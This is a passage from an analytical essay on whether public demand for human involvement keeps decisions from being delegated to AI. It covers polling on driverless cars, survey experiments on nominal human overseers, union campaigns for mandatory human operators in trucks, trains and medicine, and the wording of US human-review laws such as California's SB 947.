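Polling on driverless taxis comes closer to a record of opinion over time, because pollsters have asked about them in cities with and without a service. Opinion moved furthest in San Francisco. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) reports that support there for autonomous vehicles rose from 44% to 67% between September 2023 and July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the cars, but a later poll for the San Francisco Chronicle also found more positive than negative views. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reports that, of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings.

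Supporters of autonomous vehicles mostly cited performance. In GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), 30% said the cars drove more safely than humans, and 18% said the service was dependable or efficient. The preference for human drivers seems to have rested on beliefs about performance and faded when people could watch the cars at work.

Other cities haven't followed yet. Colorado Politics' *Denverites are wary of bus rapid transit and Waymo, voter survey says* (2026) reports that in early August 2026, weeks before Waymo opened in Denver, 32% of the city's voters thought they were likely to use it and 58% thought they weren't. Fox 7 Austin's *Poll* covers three Texan cities that already have a service, where 36% of people in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered the cars safe. That poll was run by a group campaigning for stricter rules, whose interest was the opposite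 of GrowSF's. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 most residents of Los Angeles County were sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had used such a service recently.

Having driverless cars in town evidently isn't enough to change people's minds, but riding in one may be. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 40% of Americans who had taken a driverless ride said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, against 5% of those who hadn't. Some of that gap must come from who chooses to ride. Only 5% of adults had taken a driverless ride, so if riding does change minds, the national figures may move quickly once more people try it.

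Head Topics' *Poll* reports a November 2026 survey by the firm Liaison Strategies in Toronto, where Waymo has no service yet. When a ride cost $20 and came equally fast either way, 71% chose a car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, nearly 60% still chose the driver and 27% chose Waymo. Many may have chosen the driver for safety, since 45% thought driverless cars would make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling.

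Asking whether people would want a driver even if the cars were safe and cheaper separates the motives better. In a consumer poll that the website techyes reported second-hand, 32% said yes. At least in that poll, 32% is an upper limit on the share of people who would want a driver however well the cars performed, because some of them probably didn't believe the cars would be safe.

Standing can also favour the machine. Jessie Wolinsky, a legally blind woman in San Francisco who has taken 644 Waymo rides, said in the Los Angeles Times' *I feel safer around a Waymo* (2026) that the cars had let her travel alone for the first time. She valued the absence of a human driver and mentioned unsettling experiences with male drivers at night.

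Lifts are the older precedent. Many had human operators until the middle of the twentieth century, and hardly anyone now asks for one. We can't tell from this whether passengers changed their minds or building owners just stopped paying for operators. Lift operators also didn't judge their passengers, and taxi drivers do so only when deciding whether to stop for them. People who learn to trust a driverless car with their safety may still refuse to let a machine decide whether they go to prison.

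## Whether a human in name only satisfies the public

A patient can't know from a doctor's signature on a denial whether the doctor read the file. Researchers can easily tell respondents that a human is involved in a decision, but it is much harder to convey how well that human does the job. Most experiments therefore measure how people respond to the label of human involvement, not to the quality of the human's work. If the label is all people want, a nominal checkpoint will satisfy them, and it usually costs less than a meaningful one.

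### One sentence about a professional

The strongest evidence for the label comes from Waldman and Martin. They had 294 Mechanical Turk workers rate thirty short scenarios each, in which a computer program made decisions for a public body. The program chose which potholes to repair, which schools got state funds, which neighbourhoods the police patrolled, which health services patients received or which prisoners got parole. Each scenario gave the share of decisions that had been wrong, from 10% to 50%, and said that the organisation notified citizens that a program made the decision, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or did neither. Respondents used a slider to show how far they agreed that "this decision is legitimate", on a scale scored from −100 to +100.

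Hiring the professional added 11.1 points compared with only notifying citizens, while doing neither subtracted 23 points. Each extra ten percentage points of error subtracted 10.8 points, so the sentence about the professional offset roughly ten more wrong decisions in every hundred.

A separate group of 305 people rated the same decisions made by humans without a program. Their average rating was −8.7, against +8.9 for the program with an overseer. If that held outside the survey, an agency could improve its standing with the public by replacing its staff with software and hiring one overseer. The comparison isn't quite even, because the scenarios about human deciders mentioned no overseer, and respondents marked humans down more than programs for making mistakes and for using people's browsing history.

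Waldman and Martin expected the overseer to matter less as decisions became more important, but the opposite happened. Compared with notice, the overseer added 19 points for parole, 17 for police patrols, 13 for health services and 9 for school funding. For potholes it added 2, indistinguishable from zero. People want a human most where the stakes are highest, which is encouraging for the idea that demand for legitimacy can slow delegation to AI. But those are also the decisions where an agency gains the most goodwill from a single sentence mentioning a human overseer.

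The sentence gave very little assurance. In the examples in the paper's appendix, the organisation hires "a privacy professional", even for decisions about potholes and Medicare services. Someone trained in data protection has no obvious way of knowing which patient needs a wheelchair. Of the five conditions for a meaningful checkpoint, the scenario hinted only at skill, and in the wrong field. It didn't mention whether this person saw individual cases or could reverse a decision.

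Waldman and Martin conclude that the human helped even when significant errors were likely. However, they average the 11.1 points over all the error rates and report no test of whether the overseer's value shrank as errors grew. If the effects of the overseer and the errors simply add up, the program with an overseer would keep a positive rating until between 30% and 40% of its decisions were wrong. It is also unclear how respondents interpreted the errors. Some may have thought that the overseer had been there all along and missed them, and others that the organisation was hiring her to fix the problem. Only the first group would have been approving of an overseer who was visibly ineffective.

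### When a company hires the overseer

The same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, found something quite different when they asked about companies in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). They ran nine surveys of 384 to 538 people each, using the same kind of scenario and the same slider. Here a company's program chose online adverts, suggested songs, took down videos, hired staff or decided which insurance claims to pay. The insurance program based its decisions on how likely the policyholder was to fight. Four of the surveys varied the safeguard the company told people about, including a hired professional and a right of appeal to a review board.

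The table shows how many points each safeguard added compared with notice alone. The last row gives Waldman and Martin's result for public bodies. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| What the scenario included besides the decision and the safeguard | Hired overseer | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | −6.5* | +4.5* |
| An extra factor the program had used, such as race or the day of the week | −2.8 | +1.1 |
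| An extra factor and a good or bad outcome | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| A good or bad outcome | −0.4 | +8.3* |
| Public bodies: an error rate and the source of the data | +11.1* | not tested |

A company's hired overseer never did measurably better than notice, and in one survey it did worse. The right of appeal raised ratings in the two surveys where the program hadn't used an extra factor, and it raised them much more for bad outcomes than for good ones. When the outcome was bad, the average rating was −4 if the scenario mentioned no safeguard and +18 if the person could appeal. When the outcome was good, the averages were 33 and 36. Those averages come from different surveys, so the 8.3 points in the table are a safer estimate of the effect of an appeal. Respondents rated a decision based partly on race at −33 when it went against the person, even if the person could appeal.

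Nearly the same sentence about an overseer helped a parole board but did nothing for a company, perhaps because people suspect that a professional on the company's payroll will side with the company. Martin and Waldman similarly predict that safeguards will add little if people see them as serving corporate self-interest. But the company scenarios also gave no error rates, so the overseer had nothing obvious to correct. They also included adverts and playlists, where an overseer may be as pointless as for potholes. The paper gives no separate figure for the overseer in hiring and insurance, so these explanations are hard to tell apart.

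A right of appeal is closer to a meaningful checkpoint, because the person affected can start the process and gets an answer. It may be the better thing to demand. But in these surveys it was still only a label, since respondents weren't told how often the review board reversed a decision.

### What the human is supposed to do

Other experiments describe the human's role in a little more detail. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional process for deciding on a holiday or home loan. The descriptions varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, and whether applicants could contest the result. Explanations raised ratings of how fairly the lender informed people, and the right to contest raised ratings of how fair the procedure was. They found no evidence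 that the overseer changed either rating. When they broke the ratings into parts, there were signs that the overseer made the process look less consistent and more open to bias, which is a reasonable worry if the human steps in for only some applicants.

With 267 people spread over so many versions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The human's role was also narrow, checking only the cases in which the AI had low confidence. This describes much real oversight more accurately than a professional who oversees "the decision" does, and perhaps respondents gave it less credit for that reason.

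A later experiment by some of the same researchers was more favourable to human involvement. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals, either with AI alone or with a human and AI together. They rated the human and AI together as more able and more benevolent than AI alone, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they also saw more integrity. People who rated the decision-maker as more able and honest also rated the process as fairer. The researchers infer that adding a human raises fairness ratings by improving those impressions. That is plausible, but people who already think a process is fair may also think better of whoever runs it.

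The 2025 paper suggests that the human's role might explain why some experiments found a difference and others didn't. In the loan study and one other experiment, neither of which found a difference, the human supervised the algorithm. In Nagtegaal's experiment with public employees, the human received the algorithm's output as advice and then decided. The employees rated this as fairer than full automation for simple tasks, but for complex tasks the result depended on whether they saw the alternatives side by side. If this pattern is real, people notice something about the human's work, at least when a description spells it out. Three or four experiments that also differ in setting, respondents and measures can't establish the pattern. It also fits poorly with the responses of the job seekers, who gave almost as much credit to a human who saw only the applicants the AI had passed as to one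 who could see them all.

### How little control people settle for

Two further studies gave participants real power over an algorithm, and so could measure what the human did as well as the human's nominal role. In both, participants made the decisions, like a loan officer, rather than being affected by them.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Those who had to submit the estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it freely chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 against 41 on a 100-point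 scale).

People who could adjust the estimates made slightly worse predictions than those who couldn't, missing the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they changed the worst ones least. They altered 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others, and when they altered these very bad estimates, they moved them by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3).

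These participants could change the result and earn a cash bonus for getting it right, but they couldn't tell a bad estimate from a good one. They saw the same nine facts about each student as the model did and got no feedback. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have thought them conscientious. Sele and Chugunova say that experts who know things the model doesn't might do better, but that experts may also give the algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves.

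People seem to need very little control over a model to become more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Others could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20. Participants were considerably more willing to use the model if they could change its forecasts, even within these limits.

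In a second study, the amount by which people could adjust the forecasts had little effect on whether they chose the model. In a third, people who could make only limited changes were about as satisfied as people who could make any change they liked. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but don't particularly want more.

They present this as good news, and for their purposes it is. Their participants would otherwise have relied on their own, worse forecasts, and being able to adjust the model's forecasts slightly made them more accurate because it led them to use the model. The finding is less welcome for human control of AI. A hospital that wants its doctors to accept a diagnostic system could let them adjust its output within a narrow band, and the doctors might feel in charge. Neither study asked anyone in the patient's position, so it is unclear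 whether patients would be as easily satisfied by a doctor with so little control.

### An experiment on the work itself

People could accept the label "human in the loop" for two reasons. They may care only that a human is present, in which case a nominal checkpoint satisfies them. Or they may care about the work the human is supposed to do and assume that the human does it. Waldman and Martin lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that a human in the loop may reassure people that someone is checking the results, although the phrase covers a wide range of practices. If that explanation is right, the label will reassure people only until they learn that the human isn't doing the work.

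Respondents who read the scenarios about a hired professional did not learn how long she spent on a case or how often she changed a decision. An experiment that varied those facts would settle much of the question. It could use the parole scenario with a fixed error rate. One group would read that the professional spends twenty minutes on each file and changes one decision in ten. A second would read that she spends two seconds and changes one in a thousand, and a third would read only that citizens receive notice.

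If the professional who spent two seconds on review scored no better than notice alone, the public wants meaningful review, and exposing nominal review would create pressure to fix it. If she scored as well as the professional who spent twenty minutes, exposure would achieve little, and advocates of human control could no longer count on public opinion to keep review meaningful.

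## Union and professional campaigns for mandatory human operators

Even a strong public preference doesn't become law by itself. A motorist who would like a human in the truck behind her gains too little from a law requiring one to lobby for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Truck drivers have their livelihoods at stake, and their union already has dues, staff and lobbyists.

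The two groups need each other. A union that asked a legislature only to protect its members' wages would win few votes from outside its own districts, but it can win nearly every vote by asking for a safety rule that most voters like. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported those laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell liquor while the bars were shut.

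If organised workers do most of the campaigning, the rules that slow delegation to AI will tend to cover the jobs those workers hold, whether or not those jobs involve the decisions people most want a human to make. Truck driving is an example, since drivers don't judge anyone and the public worries about driverless trucks mostly because of crashes.

### Colorado's two vetoes

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck drivers, has backed bills around the country that would require a human in self-driving trucks. By May 2025 it had seen "limited success", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025). It came closest in Colorado, where a 2025 bill, HB25-1122, would have banned self-driving commercial vehicles unless someone with a commercial driver's licence was aboard to watch the driving and intervene when necessary.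 If the vehicle carried hazardous materials, that person would have had to sit in the driver's seat. Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offence.

The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed the House 55 to 9 and the Senate 27 to 8, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, vetoed it that May. He argued that human error causes most accidents, that self-driving trucks could reduce them, and that a 2017 state law already provided for reviewing the technology. He also called the bill a first-in-the-nation prohibition on testing and operating autonomous commercial vehicles, and wrote that "No other state has such a mandate", as quoted by Truck Driver News.

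Both claims were too strong. Kentucky already required a human aboard the heaviest automated trucks, and California banned heavy self-driving vehicles. The Colorado bill allowed companies to test and operate automated trucks if they paid someone to ride in them.

In 2026 the sponsors tried to avoid needing the governor's signature, which Colorado doesn't require for bills that the legislature refers to the voters. As introduced, HB26-1286 would have put the human-operator rule on the ballot, and in March the drivers' local branch, Teamsters Local 455 (2026), rallied at the capitol for what it called the first statewide ballot question on autonomous vehicles. But the referendum had been dropped by the time the bill reached the Senate in May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) would have restored it and set the vote for November 3, 2026. The Senate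 Appropriations Committee rejected the amendment by 4 votes to 3.

The full Senate passed the bill without the requirement the next day, by 27 to 8. The House had already done so by 59 to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). The sponsors had made the requirement easier to accept than the 2025 version by having it expire in September 2031 and requiring the head of the state patrol to report beforehand on whether it had made the highways safer. Even so, the state patrol and the transport department both testified against it.

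Polis vetoed the bill on May 28. He had offered to accept a narrower one covering oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous loads. The Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026) reports that he said his suggestions had been rejected. Both chambers had passed the bill by more than the two thirds needed to override a veto, but the session had already ended. One more committee vote for the referendum would have sent the question to voters instead of the governor.

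### Other states

Bills in other states vary in which vehicles they cover and what they require of the human. The table below draws on *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights* and *Lawmakers scramble as driverless truck debate reignites*, both from the truckers' trade magazine Land Line, and on Iowa Public Radio's *Self-driving cars would need a human in the vehicle*.

| State (2026 bill) | Vehicles covered | What the bill would require |
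|---|---|---|
| Iowa (HF 2375) | Commercial vehicles, including robotaxis | A licensed driver in the vehicle |
| Minnesota (HF3810/SF4014) | Commercial vehicles of any weight | A licensed operator in the driver's seat, actively monitoring steering, braking and lane changes |
| Florida (H1469) | Commercial vehicles carrying goods or passengers | A licensed human operator inside |
| Florida (S1258) | Autonomous trucks delivering goods to businesses | A licensed human operator inside |
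| New York (S7956) | Vehicles over 10,000 pounds | A human operator riding along |
| Alabama (SB222) | Trucks with oversized or overweight loads that need a permit | A human driver on board |

Alabama's bill differs from the others because the state's transport department asked for it. The state Senate passed it unanimously. The bill is close to the compromise that Polis offered in Colorado, and it suggests that a narrow mandate can win support without a union if the agency responsible for the roads wants one. The Teamsters have little reason to prefer a narrow mandate, since most of their members don't haul oversized loads.

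Legislatures can also set mandates to expire. In 2024 Kentucky's legislators overrode their governor's veto to allow self-driving trucks, but required a human aboard those over 62,000 pounds through July 2026. A bill this year, HB223, proposed replacing that rule with a lasting requirement for a licensed driver. Missouri's legislators have been considering bills that would allow fully driverless trucks and stop cities from banning them.

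### The fight over California's permits

California had banned heavy self-driving vehicles for about a decade (Riquelmy, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). No other state had such a ban, according to *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The Teamsters also wanted a law that would require a driver if the ban ever ended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed such a bill in 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and another in 2024.

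Newsom and Polis were both barred from seeking another term when they vetoed these bills, while many of the legislators who voted for the bills would face voters again. That might help explain why the public's preference prevailed in the legislatures but not with the governors. But two governors are very little evidence, and both may have believed the arguments they gave.

In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban. Companies can now apply for permits in stages, starting with a safety driver in the truck, and must log 500,000 test miles at each stage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026). The safety driver is required for a testing stage that a company can eventually move past.

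The Teamsters sued in August. They argue that California requires an agency to publish a full economic study of any rule with costs or benefits above $50 million in a year, and that the DMV avoided this by estimating the cost at $5.8 million. They don't claim that the law entitles anyone to a human driver. Riquelmy reports that the union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million in the first year. A good part of that is money that trucking companies would spend on buildings, vehicles and staff in California, so the union is relying in court on the same investment that supporters of the rules would cite in their favour.

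Press reports of the jobs at risk range from 200,000 to 400,000. The complaint says that driverless trucks have "the potential to eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers. It adds, in a sentence quoted in TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules* (2026), that a similarly large number of self-employed drivers of lighter commercial vehicles "could also be impacted". *The California Teamsters Union Is Suing The State Over Self-Driving Trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reaches 400,000 by adding the two groups together and treating both as job losses. Even the lower figure is the union's own and has no date attached. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state's freight trucking has more than 130,000 drivers.

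William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the newspaper that the decision wasn't rushed, because the DMV had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions. That doesn't answer the legal claim, because an agency can hold many hearings and still skip a legally required study.

The union is also campaigning outside the court. Teamsters California (2026) cites a poll, without naming the pollster, in which four in five Californian voters supported requiring a human safety operator in all self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. Xavier Becerra, who is running for governor in November, has promised to reverse the rules, so the mandate may depend more on the election than on the judge's decision.

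### Safety gains forgone, and the unions' reply

Critics make two main arguments against these mandates. The first is that if machines drive better than people, a law that delays them will cause deaths. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) cites the federal road safety agency's finding that human error or misbehaviour is a critical factor in more than 90% of crashes.

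Polis had made a similar argument about driver error in his 2025 veto letter. Nate McCarty, a Teamster who has driven trucks for 22 years, objected in CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks* that this groups professional drivers with everyone else on the road. He is right that figures for all drivers are weak evidence about trucks driven by people with commercial licences. They are also weak evidence about machines, because a computer wouldn't necessarily have avoided a crash in which a human erred, and computers can make mistakes that humans wouldn't. The Teamsters point to Waymo's taxis, which stalled in the road during a blackout in San Francisco and have blocked emergency crews.

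The critics' argument also has a gap. A truck with good software and a licensed driver keeps whatever safety the software provides, so the mandate leads to more deaths only if companies won't buy the software unless they can also stop paying the driver. That is quite plausible, since drivers' pay is one of the largest costs of running a truck, but it makes the safety argument depend on the savings in pay. If the software prevented enough crashes to pay for itself through lower insurance and repair bills, companies would install it even with the mandate.

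The other argument is that the unions are using safety as a cover for protecting jobs. The R Street Institute makes this argument about the Teamsters. It concedes that the union may be right about the missing study, but objects that the union is suing to restore the ban without asking for the study. According to Riquelmy, however, the union also asks the court to classify the rules as major, which would require the DMV to do the study.

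The union is also open about its interest, and its press release calls driverless trucks an "existential threat to the livelihoods" of its members. At a DMV hearing, though, its speakers put safety first, according to the labour newspaper People's World. Someone with a selfish reason to make a safety claim may still be right, so the union's motive is poor evidence of whether a driver makes trucks safer. It is more useful for predicting what the union would accept in exchange for giving the driver up, as the history of the railways shows.

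### Firemen on locomotives without fires

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler going by shovelling coal or controlling the flow of oil. Diesel locomotives have no such fire to tend. American railways began adopting them in the 1930s, but a national agreement won by the firemen's union in 1937 put a fireman on all but the lightest diesels. Some states also had "full-crew" laws, which set the minimum number of workers on a train. Arkansas's 1907 law required a fireman on many freight trains.

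By the 1950s diesels had replaced most steam engines, and the railways wanted to stop paying for firemen. The firemen's union answered that a fireman watched the track from the left side of the cab, checked the engines and could take over if the engineer fell ill. The railways called keeping firemen featherbedding, meaning paying people for work that nobody needs. In 1962 a presidential commission sided largely with the railways and recommended phasing out firemen on freight and yard diesels.

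After negotiations failed, Congress stopped a national strike in August 1963 by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration, the first time it had done so in peacetime. That November the arbitrators allowed the railways to eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Many long-serving firemen kept their jobs until they retired or left, while some of the newest received severance pay.

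The state laws outlasted the union contract. After campaigns backed by the railways, voters set aside California's full-crew rules in 1964 and repealed Washington's in 1966. Arkansas kept its laws, and the US Supreme Court upheld them in 1968. The trial court had found that they did little for safety, but the Supreme Court considered the evidence mixed and left the question to legislators. The firemen's union and the railways settled their dispute in 1972 with an agreement that gradually ended the fireman's job except as training for engineers.

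The rule requiring a fireman on locomotives outlasted most of his work by decades, which is longer than many people expect AI to take to transform the economy. A campaign for mandatory human operators could therefore delay the delegation of decisions to AI for a long time. But the engineer could make every decision without the fireman, so the fireman's presence did little to keep the locomotive under human control. Voters who had once wanted full crews also turned against them when they came to see them as wasteful.

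The arbitrators' award also compensated workers for the loss of their roles, with severance pay and jobs until retirement, but it did nothing for passengers who wanted a second person in the cab. A union that represents truck drivers or claims reviewers could reasonably make a similar bargain, and the human check would then disappear with the consent of the people who had defended it.

### Two people in the cab and the cockpit

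Railway unions are now campaigning to keep a second crew member, usually the conductor, on trains. Their best-known example is the 2013 disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train parked for the night by its only crew member rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 under a new president, and adopted a version in 2024 under another. These reversals followed changes of president more than changes in the evidence on crew size. The 2024 rule generally requires two crew members but lets railways apply to run trains with one. Railways challenged it in federal court.

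Airline pilots are in a stronger position because US regulations already require at least two pilots on airline flights, so their unions only have to defend the rule. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded from a study that this could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to remove a pilot, whereas Colorado's legislators had to persuade the governor to require a human operator.

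Pilots have lost this kind of dispute before. Airliners once carried a flight engineer as a third crew member, and the pilots' union wanted to keep three people in newer jets designed for two. A presidential task force found in 1981 that two were safe enough, and the third position gradually disappeared. So an existing rule helps a union only while the evidence is uncertain.

### Nurses, therapists and doctors

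States already forbid unlicensed people to practise medicine or nursing, which gives these professions a legal advantage that truck drivers lack. A professional body can present a rule about AI as an extension of these licensing laws. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with the support of the state's social workers' association. The same year Oregon stopped AI systems from using the title "nurse", a measure its nurses' union had sought. The California Medical Association sponsored a 2024 law that requires licensed clinicians to make any decision to deny care on medical grounds.

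These campaigns fit legitimacy demand better than the truck bills do, because they concern people who make judgements about patients. The campaigns also serve the members' interests. Therapists compete with chatbots for clients, and treating doctors usually get paid when the insurer approves the claim. In the California case, doctors benefit from more approvals, which most patients also want when they claim.

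Campaigns for mandatory human operators arise only where a licensed profession is organised and has something to lose. No comparable association represents job applicants whom software screens out before a recruiter sees them.

### Why presence isn't enough for the worker

A union that wins an operator's seat for its members has reason to want more, because an operator can be blamed for the failure of a system that she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs blame in a way that protects the technology and the company behind it.

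Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who had been monitoring the aircraft suddenly had to fly it by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on these, although the automation had shaped the situation the pilots faced. Another example is the operator of the Uber test car, who bore the liability for the pedestrian's death and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

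The Colorado bills could have put truck drivers in a similar position. They required the person in the cab to monitor the driving and intervene "if necessary, to avoid illegal or unsafe driving". After watching the software drive on a motorway for six hours, a driver might have only a second or two to notice a mistake. She would have the skill and authority to intervene but perhaps not the time, and she would risk her licence and reputation if she missed the mistake.

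The public's wishes and the worker's can also differ here. Legitimacy demand includes the wish that somebody answer for a decision, and a driver in a moral crumple zone satisfies that wish. The victim's family has a person to blame, and the company can show that it complied with the law. Only the driver has an immediate reason to object that she couldn't have prevented the crash.

Workers who are held responsible for a decision have a reason to ask for matching power over it. US aviation rules already give the pilot in command both direct responsibility for the aircraft and final authority over its operation. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, has asked for something similar in its principles on AI, which include a right for nurses to exercise their professional judgement.

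A union can also protect reviewers from punishment for justified refusals, which is the hardest condition to write into a law. Most American workers have no contract that protects them from dismissal without good reason, but union members usually do, and the union can take a dismissal to an arbitrator. The care coordinators whom naviHealth allegedly disciplined and dismissed for departing from its algorithm would have been in a better position to refuse under such a contract.

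## What human-review laws require in practice

Most reviewers have no union contract, so their duties and protection depend on legislation. A law can require a person to examine the evidence and reach her own conclusion, or only to take part. The difference is often a few words, which legislators tend to change late in the legislative process.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveys American bills on human review, which have multiplied since 2025, mostly in sectors such as healthcare, education and criminal justice. The bills variously require "oversight", "significant oversight", "review", "meaningful review" and "involvement". Khan sorts them into four types. Simple-review bills require a human to take part. Worker-in-command bills let the worker reject or change the machine's output. A third type gives human evaluation more weight by requiring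 a person to check the output against evidence, and a fourth reserves certain tasks for humans.

### Involvement in Virginia

Virginia passed a simple-review law for criminal justice in 2025. As introduced, *House Bill No. 1642* (Virginia General Assembly, 2025) required a qualified person to review and approve an AI recommendation before anyone used it to decide on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. The reviewer also had to record the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it.

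The enacted version is the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025). It covers more decisions, including prosecution and prison supervision, but does not require qualifications, review or written reasons. It requires the judge or official in charge to make the decision, with "the involvement of a human decision-maker". A parole official who accepts every AI recommendation after a glance would seem to comply.

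Judges also work under other rules, such as those on hearings and appeals, so the thin wording may do less harm in a courtroom than in an insurance office. Khan reports even weaker bills elsewhere. Some only require companies to report whether a human reviews their decisions. Others waive the duty to disclose AI use if a human has reviewed the document, which gives companies a reason to make the review as quick as possible.

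### The right to override

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a worker-in-command bill for healthcare in October 2025. LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists it as pending in committee. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would apply to hospitals and health insurers, including the staff who decide whether an insurer will pay for a treatment.

Employers would need a policy ensuring that AI output doesn't replace a professional's independent judgement. They would have to train her in the system's limitations and let her override the system's output when she judges that appropriate for the patient. They couldn't dismiss her, mark down her performance review or give her a worse schedule for overriding it. The penalty for such retaliation could reach $76,987, or ten times that for repeat violations.

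This deals directly with the incentive condition but does less to ensure that reviewers have enough time. Under the bill, a scorecard of how fast each doctor clears cases, like Cigna's, could remain legal if the employer didn't tie it to overrides. But disagreeing with a machine usually takes longer than agreeing with it, so a manager who marks down slow reviewers will mostly mark down those who override it. Khan describes a California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, that originally addressed this problem by banning performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendations. A later version dropped the ban.

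The federal bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often a particular professional overrides the system. That protects reviewers from pressure, though it could make a rubber-stamping reviewer harder to spot. It makes exceptions for court cases and official proceedings over malpractice or breaches of the law, and it lets employers review how well the AI itself performs.

### What survived in California

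On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", a year after vetoing a broader bill. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision.

Legislators kept the duty to corroborate but removed the requirement for an independent investigation, which gave that duty most of its force. The bill still required a human reviewer to conduct one in late June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Khan, writing in August, describes a similar version, in which reviewers compile their own evidence. The legislature had sent the bill to the governor by early September, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The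 signed text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), doesn't mention an investigation. It lets the human corroborate the decision with either the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews.

That "or" could decide a case. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A human checks her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. But suppose the leave appears only in her personnel file, and the reviewer looks only at the timecards. The absences are real, so the timecards corroborate the flag. Rechecking the same data can catch a calculation error, but it won't reveal missing information such as her leave. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026) reports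 that managers must back up the AI with other evidence, which describes the June bill better than the law.

Under the law, if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire anyone. She doesn't need her manager to agree.

The statute also doesn't define "primarily," and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts litigation over the word's meaning. An employer could say that the software's score was one factor among several and skip the corroboration. Legislators partly anticipated this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

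The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes twenty minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $20, so skipping it saves money on average whenever the chance of a penalty is below 4%. Punitive damages and legal fees could make a violation much more expensive, but only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors clearly have the power to bring a case. Legislators removed a clause from the bill that would have let workers sue for damages, though employees may try to sue under a separate California statute that lets them enforce labour law.

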